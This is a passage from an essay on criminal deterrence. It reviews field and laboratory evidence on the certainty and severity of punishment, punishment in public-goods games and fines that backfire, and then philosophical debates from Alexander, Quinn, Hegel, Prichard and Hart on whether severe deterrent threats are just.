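Nagin suggests that catching people matters so much because arrest brings penalties of its own, such as a family's anger or the loss of a job. Suppose a clerk has a 20 per cent chance of arrest for fraud. Arrest would cost him £6,000 in lost work and reputation, and half of those arrested also receive an £8,000 fine. His expected loss is 20 per cent of £10,000, or £2,000. Increasing the chance of arrest by a tenth raises it to £2,200, while increasing the fine by a tenth raises it only to £2,080. Certainty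 can therefore deter more than severity even if offenders do not have the taste for risk that Becker used to explain the difference.

Most of the evidence that severity does little to deter crime concerns sentences that were already long. Summaries of this research often make the claim, including NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a fact sheet from the US Justice Department's research agency. The agency later added a clarification that short and moderate sentences may deter. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013), an earlier review for economists, found at most a modest effect from lengthening long sentences, and listed the effect of shorter ones among the questions that most needed research. The Finnish and Brazilian studies have since strengthened the case that some increases in severity deter crime.

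Whether the death penalty deters murder is also an open question. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, takes decades of failure to find an effect as strong evidence that executions don't deter. But the National Academy of Sciences, whose report he cites, said the research was uninformative about whether capital punishment raises the murder rate, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Researchers may have failed to find an effect because none exists, or because executions are too rare for their methods to detect one.

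These studies also don't show that existing penalties have no effect. Nagin draws a curve in which crime falls steeply as sentences rise from zero, then levels off. Where the curve is flat, adding five years to a sentence makes almost no difference, but abolishing the sentence might increase crime sharply. If a penalty already makes an offence irrational for nearly everyone, increasing it can't deter many more people. Those who still offend may not know the penalty, may think they won't be caught, or may not be weighing the consequences.

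### The risk that offenders believe in

In October 1967 Britain made it an offence to drive with more than 0.08 per cent alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell sharply, then climbed most of the way back over the next few years, although the law and its penalties stayed the same. The American sociologist H. Laurence Ross suggested that publicity had at first led drivers to overestimate their chance of being caught. By 1970 the police were giving only one breath test for every two million miles driven, and drivers had found this out. A government can deter people who overestimate the risk of being caught, but only until they learn from experience.

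People misjudge the penalty (f) as well as the chance of being caught (p). According to the NIJ, offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, so when a legislature raises a sentence from ten years to fifteen, many of the people it means to deter never hear of it. They can see a police officer on the corner for themselves, which may be part of the reason police deter more reliably than sentencing laws.

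Several of the threats that worked best reached offenders personally. The Danish police took a man's DNA, Italian prisoners knew they had unserved time waiting for them, and the New Jersey debtors received a notice. Boston police went further in Operation Ceasefire, calling members of youth gangs to meetings and warning them that if any member committed serious violence, the authorities would punish the whole gang by every legal means, including prosecution for unrelated drug offences. Other cities copied the method, with mixed results. In High Point, North Carolina, later evaluations found much smaller effects than first reported.

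A risk that people know about may still be too small to influence them. Tyler cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that a chance of punishment below about 30 per cent has little or no effect. The deterrence condition includes no such threshold. If Paternoster is right, doubling p from 5 to 10 per cent would achieve almost nothing, and a police force should concentrate on a few places or people until the risk is high enough to deter.

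Tyler considers the effects of deterrence real but weak. He cites research by Robert MacCoun on drug laws, in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. But that figure doesn't measure how many more people would use drugs if there were no risk, and most of the variation may come from how much people want them.

### Legitimacy

Tyler thinks governments rely too heavily on threats and would do better to build legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to make rules and that people have a duty to obey them. In his account, legitimacy depends mainly on whether officials act fairly. People want a chance to give their side of the story, an unbiased decision with reasons, and courteous treatment from someone who seems to care about their needs. These matter more to them than whether the decision goes their way.

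According to Tyler, people's belief that they ought to obey the law predicts their behaviour better than their estimate of the risk of punishment. Legitimacy also reduces the need for surveillance, because people who feel obliged to obey don't need watching, while a government that relies on threats has to keep watching people indefinitely.

People who respect the law may differ in many other ways from people who don't, which weakens comparisons of this kind. A man with a steady job and law-abiding friends, for example, may think well of the police and also have little reason to steal. Making the police more polite would not necessarily make a thief stop stealing. A government can also raise the number of patrols by a tenth more easily than it can raise respect for the law by a tenth, so a strong association doesn't by itself make legitimacy the better policy.

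Threats and legitimacy may also interfere with each other. Tyler describes a spiral in which harsh enforcement loses the public's trust, people cooperate less, and the authorities respond with even harsher enforcement. Some psychologists and economists argue more generally that penalties can weaken people's own reasons for behaving well. But Tyler thinks the police can avoid the spiral by using force fairly. He cites an experiment in which officers trained in fair treatment patrolled hot spots intensively, and crime fell.

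Legitimacy cannot replace the threat of punishment for the selfish man, because he feels no duty to obey. If Tyler is right about everyone else, a low crime rate doesn't show that crime is irrational, because most people might obey even if they would gain by breaking the law. But their respect for the law can still affect the selfish man's calculations. People who trust the authorities are more willing to report crimes, identify offenders and serve on juries, which makes him more likely to be punished.

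## What do controlled experiments show about threatened punishment?

Researchers who study deterrence in the field have to estimate the chance of punishment (p), guess the offender's gain (g), and rely on reported offences. In an experiment, they can set p, g and the penalty (f), tell participants these values, and record every offence. They lock nobody up, so incapacitation can't explain any drop in offences.

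An experimenter can also decide at random who faces which threat, so the penalties can't be a response to the amount of crime. But the situation she studies is artificial, and often involves only small sums of money. In *Experimental Criminal Law*, a survey of this research, Engel (2016) warns that applying the results to real life always takes a leap of faith.

In a typical experiment on theft, one participant receives some money and another can take it. *An Experimental Test of Criminal Behavior Among Juveniles and Young Adults* describes a version in which high-school and college students' decisions about stealing were generally rational responses to the possible reward and the probability and severity of punishment. But Engel cites two experiments in which participants stole even when stealing reduced their expected profit.

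### Certainty against severity

In Becker's model, raising the penalty deters risk-averse people more than raising the chance of punishment by the same percentage. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, tested this with 139 students at the University of Queensland. In each of 30 rounds, a student could pay to comply with a rule, or break it and risk a fine. The table covers rounds in which complying cost 5 Australian dollars, so the gain from breaking the rule was $5.

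| Expected fine | Chance of inspection | Fine | Students who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 20% | $20 | 33% |
| $4 | 40% | $10 | 49% |
| $4 | 60% | $6.67 | 17% |
| $4 | 80% | $5 | 17% |
| $6 | 30% | $20 | 79% |
| $6 | 60% | $10 | 81% |
| $6 | 80% | $7.50 | 68% |
| $6 | 100% | $6 | 96% |

Friesen concluded that severity deters more than certainty. Her evidence comes from rounds like those in the top half of the table, where breaking the rule still paid on average. In six of her ten comparisons of this kind, a higher chance of inspection with a proportionately lower fine reduced compliance. In two it made no clear difference, and in two compliance rose. Where breaking the rule lost money on average, she found no consistent difference between certainty and severity.

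This is roughly what Becker's model predicts for these students. Friesen measured their attitudes to risk by having them choose between lotteries, and 83 per cent were risk-averse. A risk-averse student may comply even when breaking the rule pays a little on average, especially if the fine is large but rarely imposed. Once the expected fine exceeds the gain, the student should comply whether fines are large and rare or small and frequent.

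In the rounds where breaking the rule lost money on average, between 4 and 32 per cent of students still broke it, although they knew the exact odds. Only 4 per cent of students had shown a taste for risk in the lotteries, so the threat had made breaking the rule irrational for nearly everyone, and most of these choices were probably mistakes.

Other experiments give a different ranking. In Nagin and Pogarsky (2003), *An Experimental Investigation of Deterrence*, 256 people could earn extra money by cheating on a quiz. Fewer cheated when detection was more certain, but a more severe penalty made no difference. Friesen objected that the study's changes in certainty and severity were probably not equivalent, which makes it hard to say which deters more. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) describe the experimental results on cheating as mixed.

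Christoph Engel and Daniel Nagin tested Becker's explanation in 2015. They designed their experiment to exclude stigma and impatience, so that only attitudes to risk could affect the result. Severity deterred risk-averse participants more than certainty did, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that risk-seeking participants will respond more to certainty, but they did so only when the sanction was so frequent and severe that the offence lost money on average. A taste for risk therefore explains, at best, only part of why certainty deters more than severity in the field.

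### Why the laboratory and the field may disagree

Students may differ from offenders. Friesen describes a price-fixing experiment in which Michael Block and Vernon Gerety tested both students and prisoners. The students responded more to higher fines, and the prisoners more to a higher chance of detection. This would reconcile Friesen's results with the field evidence if prisoners like risk, but Block and Gerety found no difference when they asked both groups about hypothetical gambles. Friesen thought students might be the better subjects for studying offences such as fraud or breaches of safety rules, since many of them will become managers.

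In *Deterrence works for criminals*, Khadjavi had inmates at a German prison play a stealing game and found that they stole less when they risked punishment. The threat influenced them even though they had all committed crimes that carried real penalties, which gives the argument for deterrence some support. But the inmates knew their risk of being punished in the game, and burglars seldom know theirs.

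The penalties also differ. A risk-averse student minds a $20 fine more than twice as much as a $10 one, whereas the later years of a prison sentence may add less to its severity than the first. Apart from two rounds with no inspections, Friesen's inspection rates were at least 10 per cent, far above the chance of going to prison for most burglaries. Her results could therefore be right for fines that people know about and have a fair chance of paying, and the field studies could be right about long prison sentences.

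Unlike thieves, who usually have to give back what they stole, Friesen's students kept the $5 they had saved even if an inspector caught them. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* shows that when offenders forfeit their gains, they can respond more to certainty than to severity without liking risk. Forfeiture works like the consequences of arrest that Nagin described. A higher chance of capture makes a thief more likely to lose his loot as well as pay the fine, whereas a heavier fine doesn't change what he forfeits.

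### Heavier fines when guilt is uncertain

In Friesen's experiment, the punishment was automatic. Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, let other participants, called judges, decide whether to punish. Each judge was paired with a person who could take €4.80 meant for a children's charity. Even if the person left the money alone, it had a 50 per cent chance of disappearing by accident. The judge saw only whether the money was gone, and could then fine the person. Fining cost the judge nothing, and the fine went to the charity.

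When Feess and colleagues tripled the fine from €2.40 to €7.20, the share of people who took the money fell from 78 to 44 per cent, but the share of judges who punished also fell, from 58 to 31 per cent. In rounds where the money could not disappear by accident, judges punished almost as often at the higher fine (83 per cent) as at the lower one (86 per cent). Few people took the money in those rounds at either fine.

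Another group of participants said in advance what they would do for every possible number of punishing judges. If seven judges in twelve had punished under both fines, raising the fine would have cut theft in this group from 34 to 12 per cent. With the number who actually punished, it cut theft only to 27 per cent, so the judges' reluctance to punish removed about two-thirds of the deterrent effect.

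The heavier fine made theft more profitable. Given how often the judges punished, taking the money left a person about €1.30 better off on average than leaving it when the fine was €2.40, and about €2.20 better off when it was €7.20. The heavier fine still discouraged people from stealing, partly because they overestimated the risk of being fined. Those the researchers asked expected five judges in twelve to impose it, but fewer than four in twelve did.

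### Paying to punish

The public-goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who contributed nothing. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens on each token he gives, while the group gains 0.6. The table shows what one player earns.

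| Player's contribution | The other three give everything | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32 | 8 |
| 0 tokens | 44 | 20 |

A player earns 12 more tokens by keeping everything than by giving everything, whatever the others do. If all four keep their tokens, each earns 20 rather than the 32 they would get if all gave everything.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) had groups play this game for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions declined over time without punishment and rose with it. In groups that kept the same members, about half the players contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, while more than four-fifths contributed everything in the last round with it.

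Participants also punished in the last round and in groups that changed after every round, where a selfish player would have left the punishing to others. Many people are evidently angry enough at free riders to bear some of the cost of punishing them, so second-order free riding is less of an obstacle than it would be if everyone were purely selfish.

Later experiments often used a simpler rule, in which each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Five points are enough to make free riding irrational, because they take 15 tokens from someone who gained 12 by keeping everything. But each point destroys 4 tokens, while each extra token contributed adds only 0.6 to the group's total earnings. Punishment therefore raises that total only if each point leads to nearly seven more tokens in contributions.

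Free riders come to expect punishment only after it has been carried out often enough, so players punish most at the start of a game and the benefits come later. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the short game, the cost of punishing used up the gains from cooperation. In the long one, players rarely needed to punish once cooperation was established, and groups with punishment earned more than groups without it.

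When Anna Dreber and colleagues (2008) let players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma pay to punish each other, people cooperated more but earned no more on average, and the players who earned the most rarely punished. However, when Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose between a group with sanctions and one without, most began in the group without sanctions, but nearly everyone had joined the group with sanctions by the end.

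A much larger experiment suggests why these results differ. In 2025, Mohammed Alsobay, David Rand and colleagues reported results from about 7,100 participants who had played 360 versions of the public-goods game. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 per cent increase to a 44 per cent decrease. The best predictor of its effect was whether players could communicate. The length of the game also mattered, but how much depended on communication. So the same power to punish may benefit a group much more if its members can discuss what they expect of each other.

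In an experiment by Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner, described by Feess and colleagues, groups did worst with penalties of intermediate size. People seldom used weak penalties, so they wasted little on them, and strong penalties deterred free riding. Intermediate penalties were costly and didn't deter enough free riding.

### Punished cooperators and retaliation

Players in the game can punish cooperators as well as free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran it with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. In every city, some people punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, people also often punished those who contributed at least as much as they did. Herrmann and colleagues called this antisocial punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to fewer than 6 in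 Athens.

Antisocial punishment weakens deterrence in the same way as convicting the innocent. Suppose a free rider receives five punishment points and loses 15 tokens, while a full contributor receives two points and loses 6. Contributing saves a player 9 tokens in punishment but costs him 12, so free riding is still the better choice. If the contributor received no punishment points, contributing would save him 15 tokens and be the better choice.

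Revenge may explain some of this. A punished free rider can guess that the high contributors were responsible and punish them in the next round. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. Sixteen cities are too few to show which of these causes the others, but the pattern fits a later review by Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange. They combined 83 studies from 18 societies and found that punishment promoted cooperation more in societies with more trust.

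People unaffected by an offence differ just as widely in how willing they are to punish it. Engel describes a study of 15 societies, from nomadic foragers to city-dwellers, in which one participant divided some money with another while a third watched. The observer could give up a fifth of her money to reduce the divider's by 30 per cent. Among the Maragoli of Kenya, almost any unequal division attracted a lot of punishment. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, observers rarely punished even someone who had kept everything.

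In an experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis (2008), players learned after each round of punishment who had punished them and could pay to punish that person in return. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. The threat of retaliation made cooperators less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that had no punishment at all.

A state can protect its enforcers from much of this retaliation. A judge who fines a thief doesn't usually have to deal with him again, and attacking a judge is itself punishable. Nikiforakis's result applies most directly to people who must punish one another without a government, such as neighbours or business partners. It also applies where gangs can intimidate witnesses.

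### When a fine brings more offences

Parents at ten Israeli day-care centres sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay after closing time. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) recorded how many parents came late over four weeks. Six of the centres then spent twelve weeks fining parents ten shekels, about three dollars, for coming more than ten minutes late. At those centres the number of late parents rose until it had roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. The other four centres saw no such change.

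The title gives one explanation. Before the fine, a late parent was imposing on a teacher and may have felt guilty about it. Afterwards she was buying extra childcare at a low price. Earlier we wrote the condition that makes an offence irrational as pf + c > g, where c is guilt measured in money. A fine adds pf, but if it also reduces guilt by more than pf, the total falls. Suppose that coming late is worth 30 shekels to a mother but would make her feel guilt worth 35, so she comes on time. If a fine of 10 shekels, which she is certain to be charged, reduces her guilt to 10, the fine and the guilt add up to only 20, and it becomes rational for her to come late.

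Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and may have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. When the centre announced a fine of ten shekels, they could infer that this was the worst it would do. In that case, the fine reduced the expected sanction, and the parents behaved as deterrence theory predicts. This would also explain why they kept coming late after the fine ended, since they had learned that the centre would tolerate it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and ten centres are a small sample.

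In Friesen's experiment, students treated a fine as a price when there was nothing to infer. In one round, inspection was certain, the fine was $4 and complying cost $5. About three-quarters of the students broke the rule and paid the fine. Friesen regarded the others as mistaken, since complying cost them a dollar more.

A threat can also show distrust. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) tested this in a game between an investor and a trustee, who each started with 10 units of money. The investor could send up to 10 units, which the experimenters tripled, and say how much he wanted back. In some games he could also threaten a fine of 4 units if the trustee returned less than requested. Trustees returned about 40 per cent of the tripled amount when no fine was available, about 30 per cent when the investor threatened one, and nearly half when he could have threatened one but didn't.

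Fehr and Rockenbach took this to mean that trustees resent threats and reward investors who don't make them. But the investors chose whether to threaten, and those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Daniel Houser and colleagues (2008) therefore compared threats that investors had chosen with threats imposed by chance. Trustees behaved much the same in both cases. They usually returned what the investor asked for if it was small compared with the fine, but most returned nothing if it was large. This supports the price explanation, because trustees can't tell from a fine imposed by chance whether the investor trusts them.

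Repeat experiments have also weakened a related finding. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) found that people gave less on average when the recipient forced them to give at least a small minimum. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment several times. They also found that some people gave less when controlled, but this effect was usually too small to outweigh what the minimum secured from everyone else.

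A defender of the argument can reply that all these sanctions were too small. A selfish trustee would rather pay Fehr and Rockenbach's fine of 4 units than return 10. The mother in the example would have come on time if the fine had been 25 shekels, even with her guilt reduced to 10. Evidence from stealing games supports the reply. Feess and colleagues cite two experiments in which small sanctions led to more theft than no sanctions, but in one of them, by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch and Christina Strassmair, very strong sanctions reduced stealing.

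A large fine therefore solves this problem if somebody will impose it. The judges in Feess's experiment often would not when they were unsure whether a person was guilty. And a mother who no longer feels guilty about being late, and comes on time only because of the fine, will come late whenever the teacher forgets to check the clock.

Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair also found that selfish participants stole less as the expected sanction rose, as Becker would predict. The sanctions backfired among fair-minded participants, who had been restraining themselves without a threat. The old argument is addressed to selfish people, and these experiments don't contradict its claim about them. But a legislator has to set one fine for both groups, and if the fine is small, the fair-minded people it tempts may outnumber the selfish people it deters.

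## Is it just to threaten so much, and does the threat give a moral reason to obey?

Suppose a society could threaten offenders so effectively that nobody would gain by harming anyone else. It would still have to ask whether it had the right to make such a threat. Fining people, locking them up or killing them would normally violate their rights, so a state that does these things needs a justification.

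The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* describes a long dispute between consequentialists, who justify punishment by its results, and retributivists, who think that wrongdoers deserve it. Deterrence seems like a consequentialist aim, and if it were the only aim, punishing an innocent person would be permissible whenever that frightened enough other people. Retributivists forbid this, and they also forbid punishing the guilty more than they deserve, which rules out many of the penalties that the deterrence condition, pf > g, requires when the police catch few offenders. Some defenders of severe threats have therefore looked for a justification that relies on neither good results nor desert.

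### The Doomsday Machine

The legal philosopher Lawrence Alexander (1980), in *The Doomsday Machine*, imagined a satellite that detects every crime and reads the offender's mind. It instantly disintegrates anyone who knowingly commits a crime without excuse or justification, whether the crime is murder or deliberate overparking. Nobody can call it off, everybody knows about it, and the law forbids only acts that clearly violate other people's moral rights. Because the detection probability, p, is 1 and the penalty is death, every offence is irrational except for people willing to die to commit it.

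Killing someone for overparking seems monstrous. Alexander tried to weaken this reaction with cases in which a thief brings about his own death. A burglar telephones a house to say that he is coming that night, and asks the owner to leave the valuables in plain sight because he has a weak heart and searching may kill him. The owner hides them on a high shelf and comes home to find the burglar dead. Few people would say that the owner should have left them out. Alexander also thought that a man need not drain the moat around his castle just because a trespasser has written to say that he can't swim.

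He then looked for a morally important difference between the moat and the machine. A trespasser might survive the moat, but most of the people Alexander asked said it would make no difference if the machine caught only one offender in three. The machine might kill its victim long after the crime, but so might a guard snake whose venom took a year to work. A moat may save the owner's treasure, whereas killing a man who has already overparked saves nothing. Alexander accepted this difference but didn't see why it gave the offender grounds for complaint.

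Alexander drew two principles from these cases. The person threatened must have no right to do the act that triggers the harm, and he must have had adequate notice of the threat. Alexander argued that when both conditions hold, it is permissible for the harm to be greater than the offender deserves, even if a milder measure would have worked as well. He gave the example of a sheriff who finds 500 sunbathers trespassing on the courthouse lawn. On Alexander's view, the sheriff may set an automatic machine gun to start firing across the lawn in five minutes, warn the sunbathers and leave, instead of paying deputies to carry them off.

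Many readers will think the sheriff case refutes the principles. Alexander accepts them because he thinks competent adults may gamble away what they would otherwise deserve. If a man bets his savings on a horse, knowing the odds, and loses, he has no right to get the money back. Crime can be a gamble too, and since nobody has a right to good odds on a wrongful act, society may make the odds terrible as long as the gamble is fair. If Carl reads a sign saying that poachers will die, climbs the fence and shoots a deer, he has chosen to take the risk.

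Other writers have appealed to the offender's consent. On Petrakis's reading of Hobbes, all subjects authorise the sovereign to punish every subject, including themselves, so a thief has authorised his own punishment. Nino, in *A consensual theory of punishment* (1983), argued that someone who knowingly commits a crime consents to the legal liability that comes with it. But there are limits to what people can consent to. A lender may not kill a borrower who fails to pay, even if the borrower signed a contract that allowed it.

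### Does a warning remove the limit on punishment?

In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, first presented in 1987, Farrell defended deterrent violence partly by appealing to prior threats. But he noticed a gap in the argument, since it isn't obvious how warning someone that we will harm her justifies harming her when she ignores the warning.

Alan Goldman, another philosopher of punishment, imagined a man who warns you that he will assault you if you say anything he believes to be false. You could avoid the assault by keeping quiet, but the warning doesn't justify it. Alexander replied that you have a right to speak, so the man's threat violates Alexander's first principle. The reply is fair, but in making it Alexander concedes that a warning justifies nothing by itself. The person threatened must also be doing wrong, and some wrongs are much worse than others.

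Some legal rules seem to permit extra force after a warning. Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, mentions the rule that a person must ask for stolen property back before using force to recover it. But asking also gives the thief a chance to return the property peacefully, which is enough to explain the rule without supposing that a warning can license excessive force.

Under the principle of proportionality, a punishment must not exceed the offender's culpability. One argument for keeping this limit, even after a warning, starts from what justifies threats. An owner may threaten a thief because the theft would violate the owner's rights, and some rights matter more than others. A driver who carelessly loses control need not steer off a cliff to avoid a flower bed, though he may have to accept a serious injury to avoid killing a child. If the importance of a right limits what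 its owner can demand of a careless driver, it should also limit what the owner can threaten to do to a thief.

In his *Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel made a related criticism of Draco, the Athenian lawgiver who prescribed death for every offence. He thought such laws treated every crime as an attack on freedom in the abstract and overlooked how much each one harmed the victim's freedom in practice.

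The moat is still awkward for defenders of proportionality. *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment* (Cogley 2017) discusses another of Alexander's examples, in which a man protects his rose bushes by moving them to an island surrounded by sharks. Alexander argued that if the man may do that, he may also surround the bushes with a moat full of sharks. Cogley replies that the island makes use of an existing danger, whereas the moat creates a new one. The distinction will seem thin to a thief, who dies either way, but the sharks in the moat are there only to make theft deadly, while an owner may keep his roses wherever he likes. Someone who sees no difference between the cases could conclude that the moat is wrong rather than that the machine is permissible.

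Alexander raised a hard case against his own view. A castle owner comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser in his moat. The trespasser had fair warning, but the owner could call the crocodiles off with a whistle. If the owner must save the trespasser, then a judge who can spare a pickpocket from hanging must do so too, whatever the law threatened. Alexander left open whether the owner has this duty, but remarked that a society that accepted it would have a reason to hand punishment over to machines. Without them, it would also have trouble deterring anyone, because people would expect the judge to show mercy.

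### Quinn's argument from the right to threaten

People usually assume that we may threaten a punishment only if we would have the right to carry it out. Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, tried instead to derive the right to punish from the right to threaten. He used imaginary devices called auto-retaliators, which identify lawbreakers and harm them without any further human decision. The argument has four steps.

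1. People have a right to protect themselves by making deterrent threats.
2. This right would allow them to switch on auto-retaliators.
3. If switching on the devices violates nobody's rights, neither does the harm that an offender suffers when he triggers one.
4. Setting up a system of punishment is morally equivalent to switching on the devices.

If all four are true, punishing an offender under such a system doesn't violate his rights.

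Quinn's account avoids a problem with treating punishment as self-defence. When a court sentences Carl, the deer is already dead and punishing him can't save it. On this account, the reserve was protecting the deer earlier, when it made a threat that might have kept Carl away.

One objection to the fourth step is that a judge, unlike a machine, has a choice. Cogley argues that people who switch on an auto-retaliator foresee that it will harm someone but don't intend the harm, whereas a judge who sends a man to prison does intend it. The judge could refuse or resign, even though she may feel that the law leaves her no choice.

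Even if every step is sound, the argument doesn't support unlimited threats. If Anna's right to protect her £4,000 doesn't entitle her to threaten Bruno with death, it doesn't entitle her to switch on a device that would kill him, and the second step fails for that device. Any limit on what people may threaten also limits what the state may do to offenders.

Quinn also rejected punishing an aggressor solely to deter others, since this would use the aggressor as a means. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, disagreed and argued that the right of self-protection can justify punishment on that ground. If Quinn was right, a court may give Carl the sentence the law threatened but may not add five years to frighten other poachers.

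Cogley prefers to justify punishment by a principle about who should bear unavoidable harm. If either an attacker or his victim must suffer because of the attacker's wrongdoing, it is fair for the attacker to suffer, provided that the harm is proportionate. Letting an attacker go unpunished may encourage others, so punishing him shifts some of the future harm from their victims to him. David Boonin, who wants to abolish punishment, objected that this reasoning would also allow the state to punish an offender's child if that saved five other innocent people. Cogley replied that the state may shift harm only onto people whose wrongdoing made it unavoidable. This restriction protects the children, but it also limits deterrence, because a father who is willing to die for revenge may be deterred only by a threat to his children.

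### Mistake, duress and ignorance

Alexander's satellite can read minds, and it spares anyone who acts by mistake, under duress or in ignorance of the law. Real courts lack that power, so it is harder to say that the offenders they punish chose their punishment.

Some people, perhaps including soldiers fighting for an unjust cause, violate the rights of others while sincerely believing they are doing right. Alexander's principles allow a state to punish them, because they were warned and their acts are in fact wrong. But he suspected this was unfair. Being mistaken about morality may be a kind of bad luck, and perhaps everyone should share the burden. A similar question arises for Quinn's argument, since people may protect themselves against a well-meaning attacker, but perhaps not by every means they may use against a malicious one.

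Duress is a problem even when the offender is fully informed. If a gang threatens to kill a clerk's daughter unless he forges an invoice, it would be absurd to say that he accepted a fair gamble, even though he knows the penalty and that forgery is wrong. A court can excuse him if it believes his story, but guilty clerks have good reason to tell the same one. It is also hard to say where duress begins. If Carl's neighbour poaches because his children are hungry, nobody has threatened him, but he has much less choice than a man betting on horses.

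Offenders' ignorance is the biggest problem for Alexander's argument, because the argument depends on notice. He asked whether offenders must know the exact sentence, and whether it matters if they underestimate their chance of getting caught. He answered that they need whatever information would make a gamble fair, but he didn't say what that was. Since offenders usually know little about penalties, many may not have had fair notice. Alexander's justification therefore requires publicity, just as deterrence does.

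Alexander considered the objection that severe penalties fall mainly on foolhardy people who underestimate risks. He thought anyone who made it was really denying that wrongdoers can choose freely. But a gambler can choose freely and still have a complaint if the casino knew he had misunderstood the odds.

Laws can also penalise people who have done nothing wrong. Alexander mentions speed bumps, which harm a reckless driver but also one rushing a sick passenger to hospital. We tolerate this because a speed bump does little damage, but we wouldn't tolerate a machine that killed both drivers.

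Innocent people whom a court convicts haven't gambled. Alexander argued that courts are as likely to make mistakes about theft as about murder, so their fallibility is no reason to punish theft less severely. This overlooks how common theft is. Suppose a country convicts ten people of murder and 1,000 of theft every year, and one conviction in a hundred is wrong. If only murder carries the death penalty, the state executes about one innocent person every ten years. If theft carries it too, the state executes about ten every year, unless the threat greatly reduces the number of thefts.

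### Hegel's objection

The German jurist Paul Johann Anselm Feuerbach based punishment on threats, and held that it must follow when someone commits a crime despite knowing the penalty. Hegel objected that this doesn't justify the threat itself. He argued that whoever threatens a person tries to coerce him through fear, as if he weren't free, and compared this to raising a stick to a dog. He added that a threat may even provoke someone to break the law to show that he is free.

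Hegel thought that a crime denies the victim's rights, and that punishment restores them by cancelling the crime. He also thought that punishment respects the criminal as a rational being, because the criminal's act lays down a law that can fairly apply to him too.

Unlike a dog, Bruno can read a statute, estimate his chances and decide whether cheating is worth the risk. Warning him in advance respects this ability, since it lets him plan to avoid punishment. But the threat appeals only to his interests, and the same threat could be used to stop him from doing something admirable. A court that also explained why he owed Anna the money would treat him more like someone who can understand right and wrong.

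Hegel allowed that the deterrent effects of punishment were worth studying, provided that the punishment was just to begin with. A state that accepted this could still hope to deter crime with penalties no higher than justice allows, but it could not keep raising them until every offence became irrational.

### The cost in privacy and liberty

A society can avoid savage penalties by catching more offenders, as Beccaria wanted. Suppose a loss of £2,000 is the most that justice allows for a theft worth £500 to the thief. The deterrence condition then requires a chance of detection above one in four. If the police can reach that rate only by reading private messages and putting cameras in people's homes, the society must choose between an unjust penalty, intrusive surveillance and profitable theft. It may therefore be unable to make some wrongs irrational by just means, even if a more ruthless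 society could.

Surveillance burdens everyone, including people who would never commit a crime. Someone who knows that officials can read her letters may stop writing to a doctor about an embarrassing illness, or to a journalist about a corrupt minister. Alexander's satellite would be far worse, because it reads minds. It is used only to check whether an offender had an excuse, but a government that controlled it could also find out who planned to vote for the opposition.

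Crime restricts liberty too, and a woman who is afraid to walk home at night may welcome a camera in her street. Some kinds of detection also intrude very little. An auditor who checks a company's invoices can make fraud riskier without learning anything about its clerks' private lives. Cruelty within a family is much harder to detect without intruding, because the evidence is in the home.

### Prichard's charge

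Now suppose the threat is just. Bruno pays Anna her £4,000 because cheating her would leave him worse off. Has the threat given him a moral reason to pay her?

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought that arguments of this kind answer the wrong question. In "Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?" (1912), he considered people who doubt whether they really ought to do their duty and ask for a proof. Philosophers since Plato had often replied that doing one's duty makes one happier. Prichard objected that even if this were true, it would only make us want to do our duty, without showing that we ought to.

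Bruno owes Anna the money because she bought the timber and trusted him to sell it. The fine gives him a prudential reason to pay, but if the legislature abolished it tomorrow, he would still owe her £4,000. Prichard didn't think any further argument could prove such an obligation. In his view, a person recognises it by thinking carefully about his situation.

This is a good objection to anyone who offers the threat as proof that cheating is wrong, but it has less force against someone who asks whether a selfish man has any reason to be honest. That question is also legitimate, and "Yes, because you will probably lose more than you gain" is a relevant answer, even if Bruno should be honest for moral reasons instead.

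### Hart's gunman

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A gunman orders a bank clerk to hand over money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. Hart wrote that we might say the clerk was obliged to hand over the money, but not that he had an obligation to do so. He used the example to criticise the theory that laws are simply orders backed by threats.

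According to Hart, a society has a rule only if enough people accept it as a standard for guiding their own behaviour and criticising others who break it. He called this attitude the internal point of view. Someone who only wants to avoid punishment sees the rule from outside, as a sign that certain acts are likely to have unpleasant results.

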